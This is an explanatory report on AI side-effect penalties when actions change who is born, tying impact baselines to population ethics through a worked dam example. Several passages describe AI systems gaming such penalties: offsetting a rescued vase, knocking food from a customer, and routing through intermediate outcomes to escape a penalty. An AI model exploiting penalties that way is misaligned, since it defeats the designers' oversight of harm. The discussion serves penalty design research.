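# Side-effect penalties when an AI's action changes who exists: narrow and wide person-affecting rules

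## Side-effect penalties and worlds with different people in them

In reinforcement learning, an AI system learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. A side-effect penalty is an amount that designers subtract from this reward for changes the system causes beyond its task. The size of the penalty depends on a comparison between the action world, which results from what the system does, and the baseline, which is usually the world as it would have been had the system done nothing.

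In the toy problems that researchers use to test such penalties, the same characters appear in both worlds that the penalty compares. Outside these problems, an action can change who comes to exist. For example, a new dam makes families move, so couples meet at different times and have different children. The penalty then compares worlds with different people in them, and it needs a rule for anyone who exists in only one. This difficulty is closely related to the non-identity problem in moral philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* describes how an act can bring people into flawed lives that are still worth having, when the only alternative for those people was never to exist.

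### Side effects and the price put on them

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) uses two examples to show what a side-effect penalty should do. In one, a robot has to get from one point to another as quickly as possible, and a vase stands on the shortest path. In the other, a robot has to make an omelette. Both robots will do something irreversible if they only maximise their reward. A good penalty should stop the first robot from breaking the vase, since it could go around it and arrive slightly later, but let the second break eggs, since it can't make an omelette otherwise.

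Designers could in principle write "do not break the vase" into the reward, but the full list of such rules would be too long to write. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, split the ideal reward into a part about the task and a part about how to behave in the surroundings whatever the task is. A designer can usually foresee what matters for the task, but the second part has to cover everything else that could go wrong. People have already arranged most of their surroundings to suit themselves, so a large change is a rough sign of damage, and a general penalty for change can stand in for the full list of rules.

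Companies ask for something similar in looser terms. OpenAI (2025), in the Model Spec that sets out how its models should behave, includes controlling side effects among the ways to limit the harm from an assistant's mistakes, and OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* applies the same demand to models that work as agents and fill in details on their own. Those are written instructions. The research literature works with a formula, which Krakovna and colleagues state for each time step as follows:

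**reward received = task reward − β × d(current state, baseline state)**

Here d measures how far the current state deviates from the baseline, and β is a weight. Suppose the penalty for breaking either the vase or the eggs is 5 after multiplying by β. Then a shortcut worth 1 doesn't justify breaking the vase, but an omelette worth 20 does justify breaking the eggs. Lindner and colleagues find that most published proposals have this form, so a designer must choose the baseline, the measure of deviation and the weight.

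Many side-effect measures list some sources of value, compare what each is worth in the two worlds, and add up the differences. Krakovna and colleagues distinguish an "absolute difference", which penalizes both increases and decreases, from a "truncated difference", which penalizes only decreases. Truncation seems the obvious choice when the sources of value are people's lives, since few would want to penalize a robot for making someone better off. Truncation also means that one person's gain does not cancel another person's loss.

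### Three baselines

A baseline is meant to filter out changes the AI did not cause. Victoria Krakovna notes in a comment (Vika (2020), in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*) that the baseline describes what happens by default, which may be quite different from what ought to happen. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) likewise observes that researchers in this area use the baseline to measure and restrain an AI's impact, not as a standard of good performance. They have mostly worked with three baselines.

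The **starting-state baseline** is the world as it stood when the AI began. A penalty measured against it covers all later changes, including those the AI didn't cause. Krakovna and colleagues test this baseline in a toy sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. Eating the dish is irreversible, so the AI is penalized if the customer eats it, even though the AI played no part. The AI therefore learns to knock the dish off the belt before it reaches the customer.

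The **inaction baseline** is the world as it would now be if the AI had done nothing from the start. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the AI is no longer penalized for it. But the baseline causes a problem if a vase is about to fall off the belt and the AI is rewarded for lifting it off. The vase breaks in the baseline, so it counts as a deviation for as long as it stays intact. The AI therefore does best by collecting its reward and then putting the vase back on the belt to break, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting.

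The **stepwise inaction baseline** is the world as it would be if the AI had taken all its earlier actions but done nothing in place of its latest one. The AI is now penalized for each action once, when it acts, so it has no reason to undo the rescue of the vase. But it also has no reason to undo anything else. In Krakovna's example, a robot opens the front door to go to the shop. The open door then becomes part of the baseline, and the robot gains nothing by closing it. The penalty also has to account for delayed effects. If a robot drops a vase from a tall building, the falling vase will soon be part of the baseline, so the calculation has to run both the actual world and the baseline forward with the AI idle and compare the results.

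Inaction is not always harmless, as Lindner and colleagues point out with the example of an AI driving a car on a highway. The baselines also differ in which people they include, which the toy problems cannot show because nobody is born in them. The starting-state baseline includes only people who already exist, so it leaves out every child born later, whatever the AI does. The inaction baseline includes the children who would have been born without the AI. In the stepwise version, once a child is on the way because of the AI's action, the baseline for its next action includes that child. The example below uses the inaction baseline because it gives the cleanest version of the problem.

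### From changed things to losses of agents

A penalty for changing things can discourage an AI from helping people. In *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination and Theory*, Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025) built a small grid in which an AI must reach a goal and can smash vats on the way. In one layout, a person is stuck in a vat near the shortest route. An AI trained only on the task smashed the vat as a shortcut, and so freed the person, in about 99% of late training episodes. With a side-effect penalty added, the rescue rate dropped to 0.3%. It rose to 99.8% only when the researchers added another reward term based on the trapped person's situation.

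The natural repair is to measure deviation by the welfare losses of those affected. Each agent's loss is its welfare in the baseline minus its welfare in the action world, or zero if it gains, and the deviation is the sum of these losses. "Agent" here means anyone whose welfare the penalty covers, not the AI that is acting. *Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) constructs penalties of this kind from other agents' value functions, which estimate how much reward each agent can still expect. A later paper by the same group, *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024), gives the example of a robot cook in a shared dormitory kitchen that should not finish the milk if others will want some.

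The students who come into that kitchen are the same students whether or not the robot finishes the milk. A sum over agents takes this for granted, since it needs two welfare figures for each name on the list. When the AI's action changes who exists, the list breaks into three groups:

- **Shared agents** exist in both the action world and the baseline. They have two figures.
- **Newcomers** exist in the action world but not in the baseline.
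- **Absent agents** exist in the baseline but not in the action world.

Newcomers and absent agents each have a figure in only one of the two worlds being compared, so the subtraction requires a rule for handling them. No published AI penalty appears to include one.

Cases where an AI's action changes who exists are close to universal once the AI acts in the real world over any length of time. Parfit (2017), in *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, points out that most people would never have been conceived had their parents' lives gone even slightly differently. Small disturbances spread until, far enough ahead, two choices lead to two quite different populations. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, make the same point about AI. Lifting a finger may shift the weather, which may delay a conception by seconds and result in a different person.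 The point also extends to software, where an AI may start other AI agents, and *How to Count AIs* (2026) describes how hard it already is to tell models, instances, agents and subagents apart.

Naiff and Goel deal with the chaos by penalizing an AI only for impact it could predict. This is sensible and probably suffices for weather, but it helps less with births. Nobody can predict which children will be born because of a dam, but an AI could easily predict that they will be different from the children who would otherwise have been born, and it could often predict how well they will live. Parfit similarly says that people can seldom foresee whether an act will raise or lower the number of future people, and may justifiably ignore that effect, but can foresee that the act will change who those people are.

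### The Dam example and four ways to count

Suppose an AI manages the water supply of a valley where two adults, Ann and Ben, now live. If the AI does nothing, a child, Cal, will be born later. If it builds a dam, Ben will lose some land, and the couple who would have had Cal will instead have a different child, Dee, whose life will be considerably harder than Cal's would have been. The figures below give each person's lifetime welfare. A life above 0 is worth living, and a life below 0 is not. We assume that one unit means the same for everybody.

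| Agent | Baseline | Dam | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 8 | 8 | shared |
| Ben | 8 | 7 | shared |
| Cal | 8 | does not exist | absent |
| Dee | does not exist | 3 | newcomer |

This is a "mixed same number" case in Parfit's classification, because three people exist either way but only some of them are the same. The case and the penalties computed from it were worked out for this report, not taken from a published paper. Leaving β aside, there are at least four ways to calculate the penalty.

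Under the **shared-only rule**, the penalty counts only losses to shared agents. Ann loses nothing and Ben loses 1, so the penalty is 1. Parfit would class this as a narrow rule, because under it an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for some particular person. Dee has no complaint because Dee would not exist without the dam, and Cal has none because Cal never exists if the dam is built.

The **totals rule** penalizes any fall in total welfare, whoever the people are. Total welfare is 24 in the baseline and 18 under Dam, so the penalty is 6. This is a wide rule because it can count the difference between Dee's welfare of 3 and the 8 Cal would have had, even though no one person's welfare drops from 8 to 3.

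The **pairing rule** is also wide, but it keeps the person-by-person comparison. It adapts a proposal from Christopher Meacham's *Person-Affecting Views and Saturating Counterpart Relations*. The rule pairs people who exist at the time of the choice with themselves. It then pairs as many later-born people as possible across the two worlds, in whatever way makes the total loss smallest. It counts losses only for people who exist in the action world. Ben falls short by 1 and Dee, paired with Cal, falls short by 5, so the penalty is 6.

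The **zero-for-absent rule** fills the gaps in the table with zeros and then counts losses as usual. Ben loses 1, and Cal loses 8 by going from 8 to 0. Dee's rise from 0 to 3 is a gain, so it adds nothing, and the penalty is 9. Meacham also gives absent people a 0 when comparing outcomes, but adds up harm only over people who exist in the outcome being assessed, so Cal's loss of 8 is not counted.

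| Rule | Calculation for Dam | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Shared-only | Ben 1 | 1 |
| Totals | 24 − 18 | 6 |
| Pairing | Ben 1 + Dee against Cal 5 | 6 |
| Zero-for-absent | Ben 1 + Cal 8 | 9 |

The totals rule and the pairing rule both give 6 only because of the numbers in this example. If the dam also raised Ann from 8 to 10, the totals rule would give 4, because Ann's gain would offset part of the loss elsewhere, while the pairing rule would still give 6. In the original case, the zero-for-absent rule gives 9 because it doesn't let Dee's gain of 3 offset part of Cal's loss of 8. If it allowed such offsetting, it would give 6 and would be the same as the totals rule.

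The pairing rule needs one more provision for worlds of unequal size. An unpaired newcomer counts only if their welfare is below 0. Suppose the dam leads to Dee at 3 and a second newcomer, Eli, at 4. Only one of them can be paired with Cal, and the rule pairs Eli because that leaves the smaller shortfall, 4. Dee is unpaired and has welfare above 0, so Dee adds nothing. The penalty is Ben's 1 plus Eli's 4, or 5. If Eli's welfare were instead −2, the rule would pair Dee with Cal, leaving a shortfall of 5, and the unpaired Eli would add 2. With Ben's 1, the penalty would be 8.

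These differences determine whether the AI builds the dam. Suppose β is 1 and the task reward is 5 for building the dam and 0 for doing nothing. Under the shared-only rule, building scores 4, so the AI builds. Building would score −1 under the totals or pairing rule and −4 under the zero-for-absent rule, so under any of these the AI leaves the valley alone. A designer who dislikes the shared-only result might raise β until building scores less than doing nothing, but that works here only because Ben loses something. If Ben had kept all 8, the shared-only penalty would be 0 however high β was.

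So the designer has to choose a rule, and the choice depends on which rule a side-effect penalty ought to use and on what an AI that is good at maximising its reward would do under each. A rule that gives a sensible figure for Dam may still reward the AI for doing something appalling when it has other options, such as arranging who gets born.

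## From 1967: counting only those who are made worse off

The shared-only rule assigns no penalty for replacing Cal with Dee. It applies the person-affecting restriction, the idea that one outcome can be worse than another only if it is worse for someone. Philosophers have argued over this idea for about sixty years.

### Narveson's question and Parfit's principles

Utilitarianism is the theory that people should aim at the greatest happiness. If the total amount of happiness is what matters, couples seem to have a duty to produce any child who would be happy. Narveson (1967), in *Utilitarianism and New Generations*, argued that utilitarianism does not imply this duty, because a calculation of utility takes for granted the existence of the people whose happiness it counts. In a passage quoted in Arrhenius (2009), *Can the Person Affecting Restriction Solve the Problems in Population Ethics?*,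 Narveson asks what anyone could compare a newborn's happiness with, since before the birth there was no child who could have been less happy.

Narveson thought a newcomer's happiness gives no reason for an act, but he made an exception for misery. If a couple expects a child to be miserable, that is a reason not to have the child, since going ahead would produce someone whose misery counts. The shared-only rule lacks this exception, so a newcomer at −2 leaves its penalty unchanged.

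Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) made the restriction famous by attacking it. Parfit worded it there as "what is bad must be bad for someone", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. His objection was the non-identity problem. He coined that name, but Gardner (2015) notes that Robert Adams, Thomas Schwartz and Parfit had identified the underlying tension somewhat independently in the 1970s.

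In an essay that he submitted the day before he died, Parfit states the idea as three separate principles:

- **Strong narrow principle about outcomes:** an outcome cannot be worse than another if it would be worse for no one.
- **Strong narrow principle about acts:** an act cannot be wrong if it would be worse for no one.
- **Weak narrow principle:** an outcome is in one way worse than another if it would be worse for people.

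One can accept the claim about acts and reject the claim about outcomes, since people may sometimes be free to do less than the best. The strong principles also go much further than the weak one. Suppose everybody chose to live for a thousand years by a method that made them infertile, so that human history ended with them. The strong principles imply that this would be neither worse nor wrong, because it would be worse for nobody. The weak principle gives no reason to call it worse, but allows that there may be other reasons.

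A side-effect penalty should grow as the outcome gets worse, so the principles about outcomes matter most here. A penalty that counts only losses to shared agents follows the strong version, since nothing else can raise it. A designer who accepts only the weak version would include those losses as one term among several.

### Ruth, Sarah and Clare

Parfit sorts choices by who would exist under each option. In same-people cases, the same individuals exist either way. In same-number cases, the number of people stays the same, but at least some of the people differ. In different-number cases, the number changes too. He gives an example of each, using a disease that kills people at forty and has no earlier effects.

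| Choice | Result | Alternative | Kind of case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth, already pregnant, refuses a painless treatment | her child lives to 40 | the same child lives to 80 | same people |
| Sarah, whose children would all have the disease, conceives | a child lives to 40 | no child | different number |
| Clare conceives now and does not wait two months | a child lives to 40 | a different child lives to 80 | same number |

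The narrow principles give the right answer about Ruth, because her child loses forty years of life if she refuses the treatment. They also match most people's view that Sarah does nothing wrong in having a child whose life is well worth living. But most people think Clare ought to wait, and the strong principles give the wrong answer in her case. If she waits, the child who would die at forty will never exist, so conceiving now is not worse for that child. Parfit suggests that people overlooked the problem partly because "it would be worse for her child" sounds true. It is true only if "her child" can mean whichever child Clare ends up with.

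Some philosophers reply that Clare violates her child's rights, or harms the child in some way that doesn't require making it worse off. Parfit answers by comparing Clare with Sarah. Each knowingly has a child who will live to forty and whose life is worth living. If Sarah's treatment of her child is not wrong, Clare's treatment of her own child cannot be what makes her act wrong. The difference is that Clare could have had another child who would have lived to eighty. For a penalty to apply to Clare's choice, it must therefore take some account of absent agents, not just measure the welfare of existing people more carefully.

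Parfit's energy case raises the same problem on a larger scale. A community picks a cheap energy policy that worsens global warming. The quality of life falls greatly over several later centuries, and floods, droughts and heat waves kill many people. Under the expensive alternative, different people would have lived much better lives. The cheap policy isn't worse for any of its apparent victims, even those it kills, because they would not have existed without it.

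Courts have decided real cases with this structure. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes "wrongful life" suits, brought on behalf of children born with serious genetic disorders after doctors failed to warn the parents or to use the available tests properly. With proper testing, the parents could have had a different child. Negligence law requires the claimant to be worse off than they would have been without the negligence, and most courts have rejected the child's claim on that ground.

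### Why later populations stop overlapping

The energy case assumes that small disturbances spread until two choices lead to different populations. A different sperm or egg would very probably have produced a different person, and neither kind of cell survives for long, so the timing of conception affects who is born. Gregory Kavka called this the "precariousness" of existence. Each child born in place of another meets and marries different people, which also shifts the timing of later conceptions. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit asked how many people could truly claim that they would have been born even if nobody had invented railways and motor cars.

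The list of shared agents therefore shrinks as the penalty is calculated further into the future. It starts with everyone alive when the AI acts, and may include some children conceived soon afterwards in distant places. After a few centuries the list is probably empty, and the shared-only rule adds no penalty for anything that happens from then on.

### When some people are in both worlds

The weak narrow principle may look safer because it applies only when some of the same people exist in both outcomes. Parfit tests it on a case in which the outcomes overlap by one person at a time. The figures are years of life.

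| Outcome | Mary | Kate | Ruth | Jill | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 70 | 50 | – | – | 120 |
| E | – | 60 | 25 | – | 85 |
| F | – | – | 30 | 10 | 40 |

Kate is the only person in both D and E, and she lives ten years longer in E, so the weak principle implies that D is worse than E. The same reasoning about Ruth implies that E is worse than F. Parfit calls these claims "the opposite of the truth". If no other consideration applies, each step down the table counts as an improvement, although the lives get much shorter.

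In another of Parfit's cases, Tom exists in the first outcome and has fifty years of pain, while Harry has one day. In the second, Tom never exists, Dick has one day of pain and Harry has two. The second outcome is worse for Harry and better for no one, so it is the worse outcome under the weak principle. Tom's fifty years of pain don't count against the first outcome, because he exists in only one of the two.

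To find which assumption causes the problem, Arrhenius splits the restriction into two clauses. The first says that one outcome is better or worse than another only if it is better or worse for at least one individual. The second says that an outcome is better if it is better for someone and worse for no one. Their implications depend on whether existing can be better or worse for a person than never existing. If it can be neither, the result is the shared-only rule, which Arrhenius calls Strict Comparativism.

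Arrhenius gives an example in which the people now alive fare equally well in two possible futures, but everyone born later has a hellish life in one and an excellent life in the other. Different people are born in each future, so Strict Comparativism cannot rank the excellent one higher. Adding Narveson's exception for miserable lives fixes this example, but the amended view still cannot rank the excellent future higher when the lives in the other are barely worth living.

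Arrhenius also doubts that the exception can be justified in the usual way. According to the standard argument, existence cannot be better for someone, because never existing would then have to be worse for that person, and there would have been no person for it to be worse for. The same argument applies to miserable lives. If someone rejects the argument and holds that a good life is better for a person than never existing, the restriction no longer excludes newcomers at all and is compatible with counting everyone's welfare equally.

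The restriction can also rank outcomes in a circle. Take three people and three outcomes, with the welfare figures that Arrhenius uses:

| Outcome | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5 | – |
| B | – | 10 | 5 |
| C | 5 | – | 10 |

B is better than A for Y, C is better than B for Z, and A is better than C for X, and in each comparison the better outcome is worse for nobody. So the ranking is circular, with each outcome better than one of the others and worse than the remaining one. Under the shared-only rule, moving from A to B or from B to C incurs no penalty, but moving directly from A to C incurs a penalty of 5, because X loses 5 (a calculation made here, not by Arrhenius). An AI whose baseline resets after every action could therefore avoid the penalty by going through B to reach C.

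One way to avoid the circle is to say only which choices are wrong, without ranking outcomes as better or worse. Arrhenius finds that this turns the circle into a dilemma in which choosing A, B or C is always wrong. If a fourth option contains only other people, whose lives are barely worth living, it becomes the only choice that is not wrong. We would then be obliged to choose it, which seems hard to accept.

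Arrhenius thinks much of the restriction's appeal comes from the weaker idea that an outcome's value depends only on how people's lives go, so that beautiful scenery nobody sees, for example, adds none. That idea is reasonable, but it gives no reason to ignore newcomers.

All these objections compare outcomes in which different people exist. Nebel (2019), in *A fixed-population problem for the person-affecting restriction*, constructs an objection in which the same two people exist in every outcome. It relies on incommensurable lives, meaning that neither is at least as good as the other. The lives of a great philosopher and a great artist may be like this. Giving one of them asthma would make that life slightly worse, but still neither life would be better than the other.

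| Outcome | Cat | Dana |
|---|---|---|
| C | philosopher with asthma | artist with asthma |
| C′ | artist with asthma | philosopher with asthma |
| D | healthy artist | healthy philosopher |

C and C′ contain the same lives with the names swapped, so an impartial judge should rank them equally. D is better than C′ for both women, so it is also better than C. But D is not better than C for either woman. For Cat, a healthy artist's life is not better than the life of a philosopher with asthma, and the same is true for Dana with the careers reversed.

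Nebel prefers to give up the restriction, but thinks its defenders would do best to say that swapping the names can make a difference. A side-effect penalty avoids the problem only by putting every life on a single numerical scale, where any two lives are either equal or one is better. A designer who doubts that welfare fits such a scale has a reason to distrust the shared-only rule even when the AI doesn't affect who is born.

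### Accepting the conclusion

David Boonin thinks the non-identity argument is sound. In his main example, Wilma can conceive now and have a blind child, Pebbles, or take pills for two months and then have a different, sighted child, Rocks. She conceives now. Pebbles is no worse off than she would otherwise have been, so on the usual account of harm Wilma has not harmed her, and nobody else is harmed either. An act that harms no one wrongs no one, and an act that wrongs no one is not wrong, so Wilma's choice is not wrong. In *Solving the Non-Identity Problem*, Boonin (2019) argues that accepting this conclusion is more satisfactory than rejecting any of the steps.

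Boonin tries to make the conclusion easier to accept by comparing Wilma with someone who does not give a modest sum to an aid agency that would save a distant child. Giving would make things go better, but many people think it is permissible not to give. He admits that the conclusion is harder to accept when a wealthy society picks a risky energy policy for slightly more comfort, and toxic waste kills tens of thousands of people five hundred years later.

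Parfit replies that the comparison with charity brings in a separate issue, how much morality can demand. That issue does not arise if the better option requires no sacrifice from anyone, violates no rights and has no other moral flaw. Choosing the much worse outcome then seems plainly wrong, even though it is worse for no one. Risberg, in *The Morality of Creating Lives Not Worth Living*, objects that Boonin's argument would also permit creating a person whose life is not worth living when the alternative was to create someone else with a very good life.

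Even if Boonin is right, his position gives little support to the shared-only rule. As Parfit reads him, Boonin accepts the strong principle about acts but rejects the one about outcomes. He agrees that Wilma makes things go much worse, but denies that she acts wrongly. A penalty meant to track how bad the outcome is would still have to apply to her choice.

In *Why Wear Blinders?*, Roberts (2019) agrees with Boonin that wrongdoing requires a victim, and agrees with him about Wilma, but disagrees about what counts as harm. In Roberts's example, Warren is about to let a sperm fertilise an egg in a dish. He adds a chemical that will impair the resulting child, Percy, perhaps because someone has paid him $100. If he had not added it, he would have thrown the contents of the dish away. Percy is no worse off than he would otherwise have been, so on Boonin's account he is not harmed. But Warren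 could have left the chemical out and let fertilisation go ahead. Roberts concludes that harm depends on what the agent could have done for the victim, regardless of what the agent would have done.

The penalty depends on the choice of baseline. If an AI in Warren's position would discard the dish by default, the inaction baseline does not contain Percy, so he counts as a newcomer under the shared-only rule and there is no penalty. A baseline in which the AI leaves out the chemical does contain him, so his loss counts.

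Roberts applies the same reasoning to the risky energy policy. Suppose Polly is one of the people whom the waste kills at forty. The safe policy could have been carried out in countless ways, and in some of them Polly would have been born and lived longer. Her chance of being born under the safe policy was tiny, but Roberts answers that it was just as tiny under the risky policy, if both chances are judged before the choice. With invented figures, a one-in-a-billion chance of a forty-year life is worth less to Polly than the same chance of an eighty-year life.

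It is a good reply to anyone who compares Polly's actual life under one policy with her slim chance of life under the other. But it works only if the choice leaves Polly's chance of being born about the same. Clare's choice doesn't meet this condition, because waiting rules out the child she would have conceived now.

### Giving some effects less weight

Parfit holds the No Difference View, on which bad effects on future lives matter just as much when they are worse for no one. Supporters of a two-tier view think such effects matter, but less than effects that make someone worse off. The two views disagree about Parfit's case of two medical programmes. One programme would test pregnant women for a treatable condition and so prevent a handicap in 1,000 children. The other would test women before conception and advise some to wait two months, so that 1,000 children without the handicap are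 born in place of 1,000 different children with it. There is money for only one. The programmes are equally good on the No Difference View, but the pregnancy programme is better on a two-tier view, because without it 1,000 particular children would be worse off than they could have been.

Parfit objects that two-tier views produce the same circle as the narrow principles. Arrhenius avoids the circle by adding up everyone's welfare in an outcome and then subtracting something for each person who could have been better off in another available outcome. In the circle above, each outcome has a total of 15 and one person who is 5 below their best available level, so all three tie at 10. But an outcome's value then depends on what else was available. Parfit thinks this cannot be right, because saving ten lives is better than saving five whether or not anyone is able to do either. Arrhenius accepts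 the dependence and treats an outcome with different alternatives as a different outcome.

The subtraction can also favour a world where everyone is worse off. Suppose the options are one person with welfare 10, the same person with welfare 6, or a different person with welfare 4. If the subtraction equals the shortfall, the life at 6 scores 2, because that person could have had 10, while the life at 4 scores 4. Arrhenius calls this implication somewhat counterintuitive, though a supporter may accept it to avoid harm.

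Parfit leaves some room for favouring people who already exist. Suppose Jack is seventy and about to die, and someone can either give him one more year or ensure that the next person born is someone who will live to eighty rather than a different person who would live to sixty. It is plausible that Jack should get the year. Parfit allows this as a claim about what people ought to do, like the claim that parents should save their own children first, but denies that giving Jack the year makes the outcome better. He also warns that if each generation favours itself in this way, the generations together might wreck the Earth.

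Tomlin (2022), in *The Impure Non-Identity Problem*, raises a difficulty for every view that gives extra weight to making someone worse off. An officer orders 2,000 soldiers to lay one landmine each. Years later, each mine seriously injures a child. Laying 1,000 or more mines causes families to leave the area, which changes which children are later born. The officer's order makes none of the injured children worse off, since without it none of them would have existed. But each soldier does make a child worse off, because if that soldier alone had refused, the other 1,999 mines would still have been laid and the same child would have been born and not injured.

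On a two-tier view, the soldiers' acts therefore seem harder to justify than the order to perform them. The view might also favour having the officer release all the mines with a button, even if this injured one extra child, because that single act would make no one worse off. Tomlin thinks such cases may push people towards the No Difference View, but reports that some philosophers are not persuaded, since groups of acts cause puzzles elsewhere in ethics too.

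Tomlin's word "impure" refers to the puzzle of whether to judge many acts separately or together, as in the landmine case, where all the injured children are born later. It does not refer to a mixture of existing and future people, as in the Dam example, which involves a single act. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports a closer parallel to the dam from David Heyd, in which someone buries broken glass in a wood before conceiving a child. The glass may injure that child, who would not otherwise have existed, and also a neighbour's child, who would. Heyd can call the act wrong solely because of the neighbour's child, just as the shared-only rule penalizes the dam solely because of Ben.

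Tomlin's cases resemble an AI that takes many small actions. Suppose one AI lays all 2,000 mines in turn, and each mine will injure one child whichever group is born. Under the shared-only rule, comparing the finished minefield with no mines at all gives a penalty of 0, because the two worlds have none of these children in common. A stepwise baseline instead compares each mine with the field just before it. The penalty then counts 1,999 injuries, leaving out only the one from the thousandth mine, because that mine changes who is born. This calculation appears in neither Tomlin's work nor the work that introduced the stepwise baseline, but it shows that the choice of baseline can matter as much as the rule for counting people.

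## From 1984: counting benefits to whoever exists

A wide principle compares the benefits one outcome gives the people who exist in it with the benefits the other outcome would give the people who would exist in that one, even if they are different people. Parfit described two such principles in 1984 and rejected both. In his last essay, published in 2017, he defended a new version and said he had been wrong to reject the idea.

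### Why Parfit first rejected wide principles

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, assumed that causing someone to exist with a life worth living benefits that person, and benefits them more the better the life is. The wide total principle counts an outcome as worse if it gives people a smaller total of benefits, minus burdens, than the other outcome would. The wide average principle counts it as worse if the average benefit per person is smaller. Both work well when the number of people stays the same. For example, Parfit describes a 14-year-old girl who could have a child now or wait. Having a child now would probably benefit that child less than waiting would benefit a different, later child, so waiting is better under both principles.

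When the number of people changes, the total principle leads to what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, because a vast number of tiny benefits can add up to more than a smaller number of large ones. The conclusion is that for any large population with very good lives, some much larger population would be better, even though its members' lives are barely worth living. One objection to adding up happiness is that it treats people as mere containers for it. That objection doesn't apply to a principle about benefits to people, and Parfit thought it harder to deny that benefiting people more makes things better.

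The average principle avoids this conclusion but leads to others that Parfit found unacceptable. Suppose ten people suffer agony for fifty years in one world, while ten million people suffer it for fifty years minus a day in another. Under the average principle, the second world is better because each person there suffers one day less.

Parfit also considered measuring benefits as changes from the alternative, which is closer to how a side-effect penalty works. In his example, each world contains everyone from the previous world plus an equal number of new people.

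| World | Population | Welfare of each person |
|---|---|---|
| A | N | 100 |
| B | 2N | 76 |
| C | 4N | 58 |

Moving from A to B leaves each original person 24 worse off and gives each new person 76, so the average gain is 26. Staying in A benefits each person by only 24, so B counts as better. C counts as better than B in the same way, by 20 to 18. But A counts as better than C, because moving directly from A to C gives an average gain of 33, while staying in A benefits each person by 42. A penalty that averaged gains and losses in this way would produce the same circular ranking.

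For same-number cases, Parfit therefore fell back on an impersonal principle that an outcome is worse if the people in it have a lower quality of life. In the later essay, he says that he should not have dismissed a strong argument just because its conclusion was implausible, and that he should have combined the total principle with one about benefits to each person.

### The Wide Principle

The later essay's version is the **Wide Principle**, which holds that an outcome is in one way worse than another if it benefits people less than the other outcome would have benefited people. When the same people exist in both outcomes, it agrees with the weak narrow principle, because whatever is worse for those people is also less good for them. The two principles can differ when someone exists in only one outcome.

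| Choice | Weak narrow principle | Wide Principle |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth's child lives to 40 and not 80 | worse | worse |
| Clare has a child who lives to 40, not a different child who lives to 80 | no verdict | worse |
| Mary lives to 70 and Kate to 50, instead of Kate to 60 and Ruth to 25 | worse, because Kate loses 10 years | better, by 120 years to 85 |
| Everyone lives for a thousand years and has no children | better, because everyone now alive lives longer | very probably much worse, given how good the future could be for later people |

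Parfit explains the difference by comparing weightlifters with sports teams. A weightlifter is good because of the weights they can lift, so if Tom is better than Dick and Dick is better than Harry, Tom must be better than Harry. But one team might always beat a second, which always beats a third, which always beats the first. "Worse for people" works like these match results when some people exist in only some of the outcomes. "How good for people" works like weightlifting, because each outcome can have its own score. The three outcomes in the last section therefore no longer form a circle. Each gives one person 10 and another 5, so all three tie.

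If we read the Wide Principle as a claim about totals, it gives the Dam example a penalty of 6, the same as the totals rule.

### Benefits without a comparison

The Wide Principle assumes that a good life can benefit someone who would otherwise never have existed. Many people reject this because they think something benefits us only if the alternative would have been worse for us. Arrhenius sets out the standard argument that, on this view, coming into existence cannot benefit us, because never existing cannot be worse for anyone.

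Parfit agrees that never existing would not have been worse for us, but denies that something can benefit us only if the alternative would have been worse for us. He takes this reply from Jeff McMahan (2012), who points out in *Causing People to Exist and Saving People's Lives* that "good for", unlike "better for", does not compare two states. A life is good for the person living it if its good things outweigh the bad.

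McMahan calls these effects **existential benefits and harms**, to distinguish them from benefits and harms to people who will exist anyway. Some existential benefits can be compared with one another. If the same person could come into existence and live to either 60 or 80, living to 80 would be better for them, although neither life would be better for them than never existing.

The argument is easier to see with a bad life. In one of Parfit's cases, we choose whether to create Sam, a man who would suffer for fifty years. Creating him would clearly be worse. Someone who thinks all harms are comparative cannot explain this by what would happen to Sam, because if he never existed, there would be no Sam to be better off. Parfit explains it by saying that Sam's life would be bad for him and his non-existence would not. This doesn't require us to imagine a non-existent Sam in a neutral state.

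Parfit supports this by imagining that Sam already exists and that we do something that fills his life with suffering, which would obviously harm him. Causing the same suffering by causing him to exist would be no less bad for him. Parfit also compares creating someone with killing someone. Killing can harm people because the rest of their lives would have been good for them, even though having ceased to exist is not a way of being badly off.

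This account also gives a reason to doubt the zero-for-absent rule. If the AI builds the dam, Cal has no life at all, rather than a life with welfare 0, so nobody suffers the loss of 8 that the rule counts. The 8 is still relevant because someone would have received it in the baseline, and a wide penalty compares it with the 3 that Dee receives.

### Bad lives and good lives

Some people accept the harm to Sam but deny that a happy person benefits from coming into existence. This view is attractive because it explains why couples must not create miserable children but need not create happy ones. Parfit argues that it "could not" be true. One might hold that harms and benefits are both comparative, or that neither has to be. But it is arbitrary to say that a bad life can be bad for someone without comparison, while a good life can be good for someone only if the alternative was worse.

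Parfit makes the same objection to Narveson's later remark that it is good to make people happy but morally neutral to make happy people. Nobody could defend the corresponding claim about misery, because creating miserable people is just as bad as making existing people miserable. Parfit accepts that our reasons to avoid harming people may be stronger than our reasons to benefit them, but only in degree. A penalty could reflect this by giving suffering extra weight while still giving happiness some weight.

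Someone could accept this argument about what is good or bad for people and still think the asymmetry holds for right and wrong. If we create a miserable person, that person can complain, but nobody can complain if we fail to create a happy one. Parfit grants that this has moral force, but replies that avoiding complaints is only part of morality. We could avoid giving anyone a complaint by doing nothing, but the people we benefit, including those we cause to exist, have reason to be grateful.

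### Benefits to all and benefits to each

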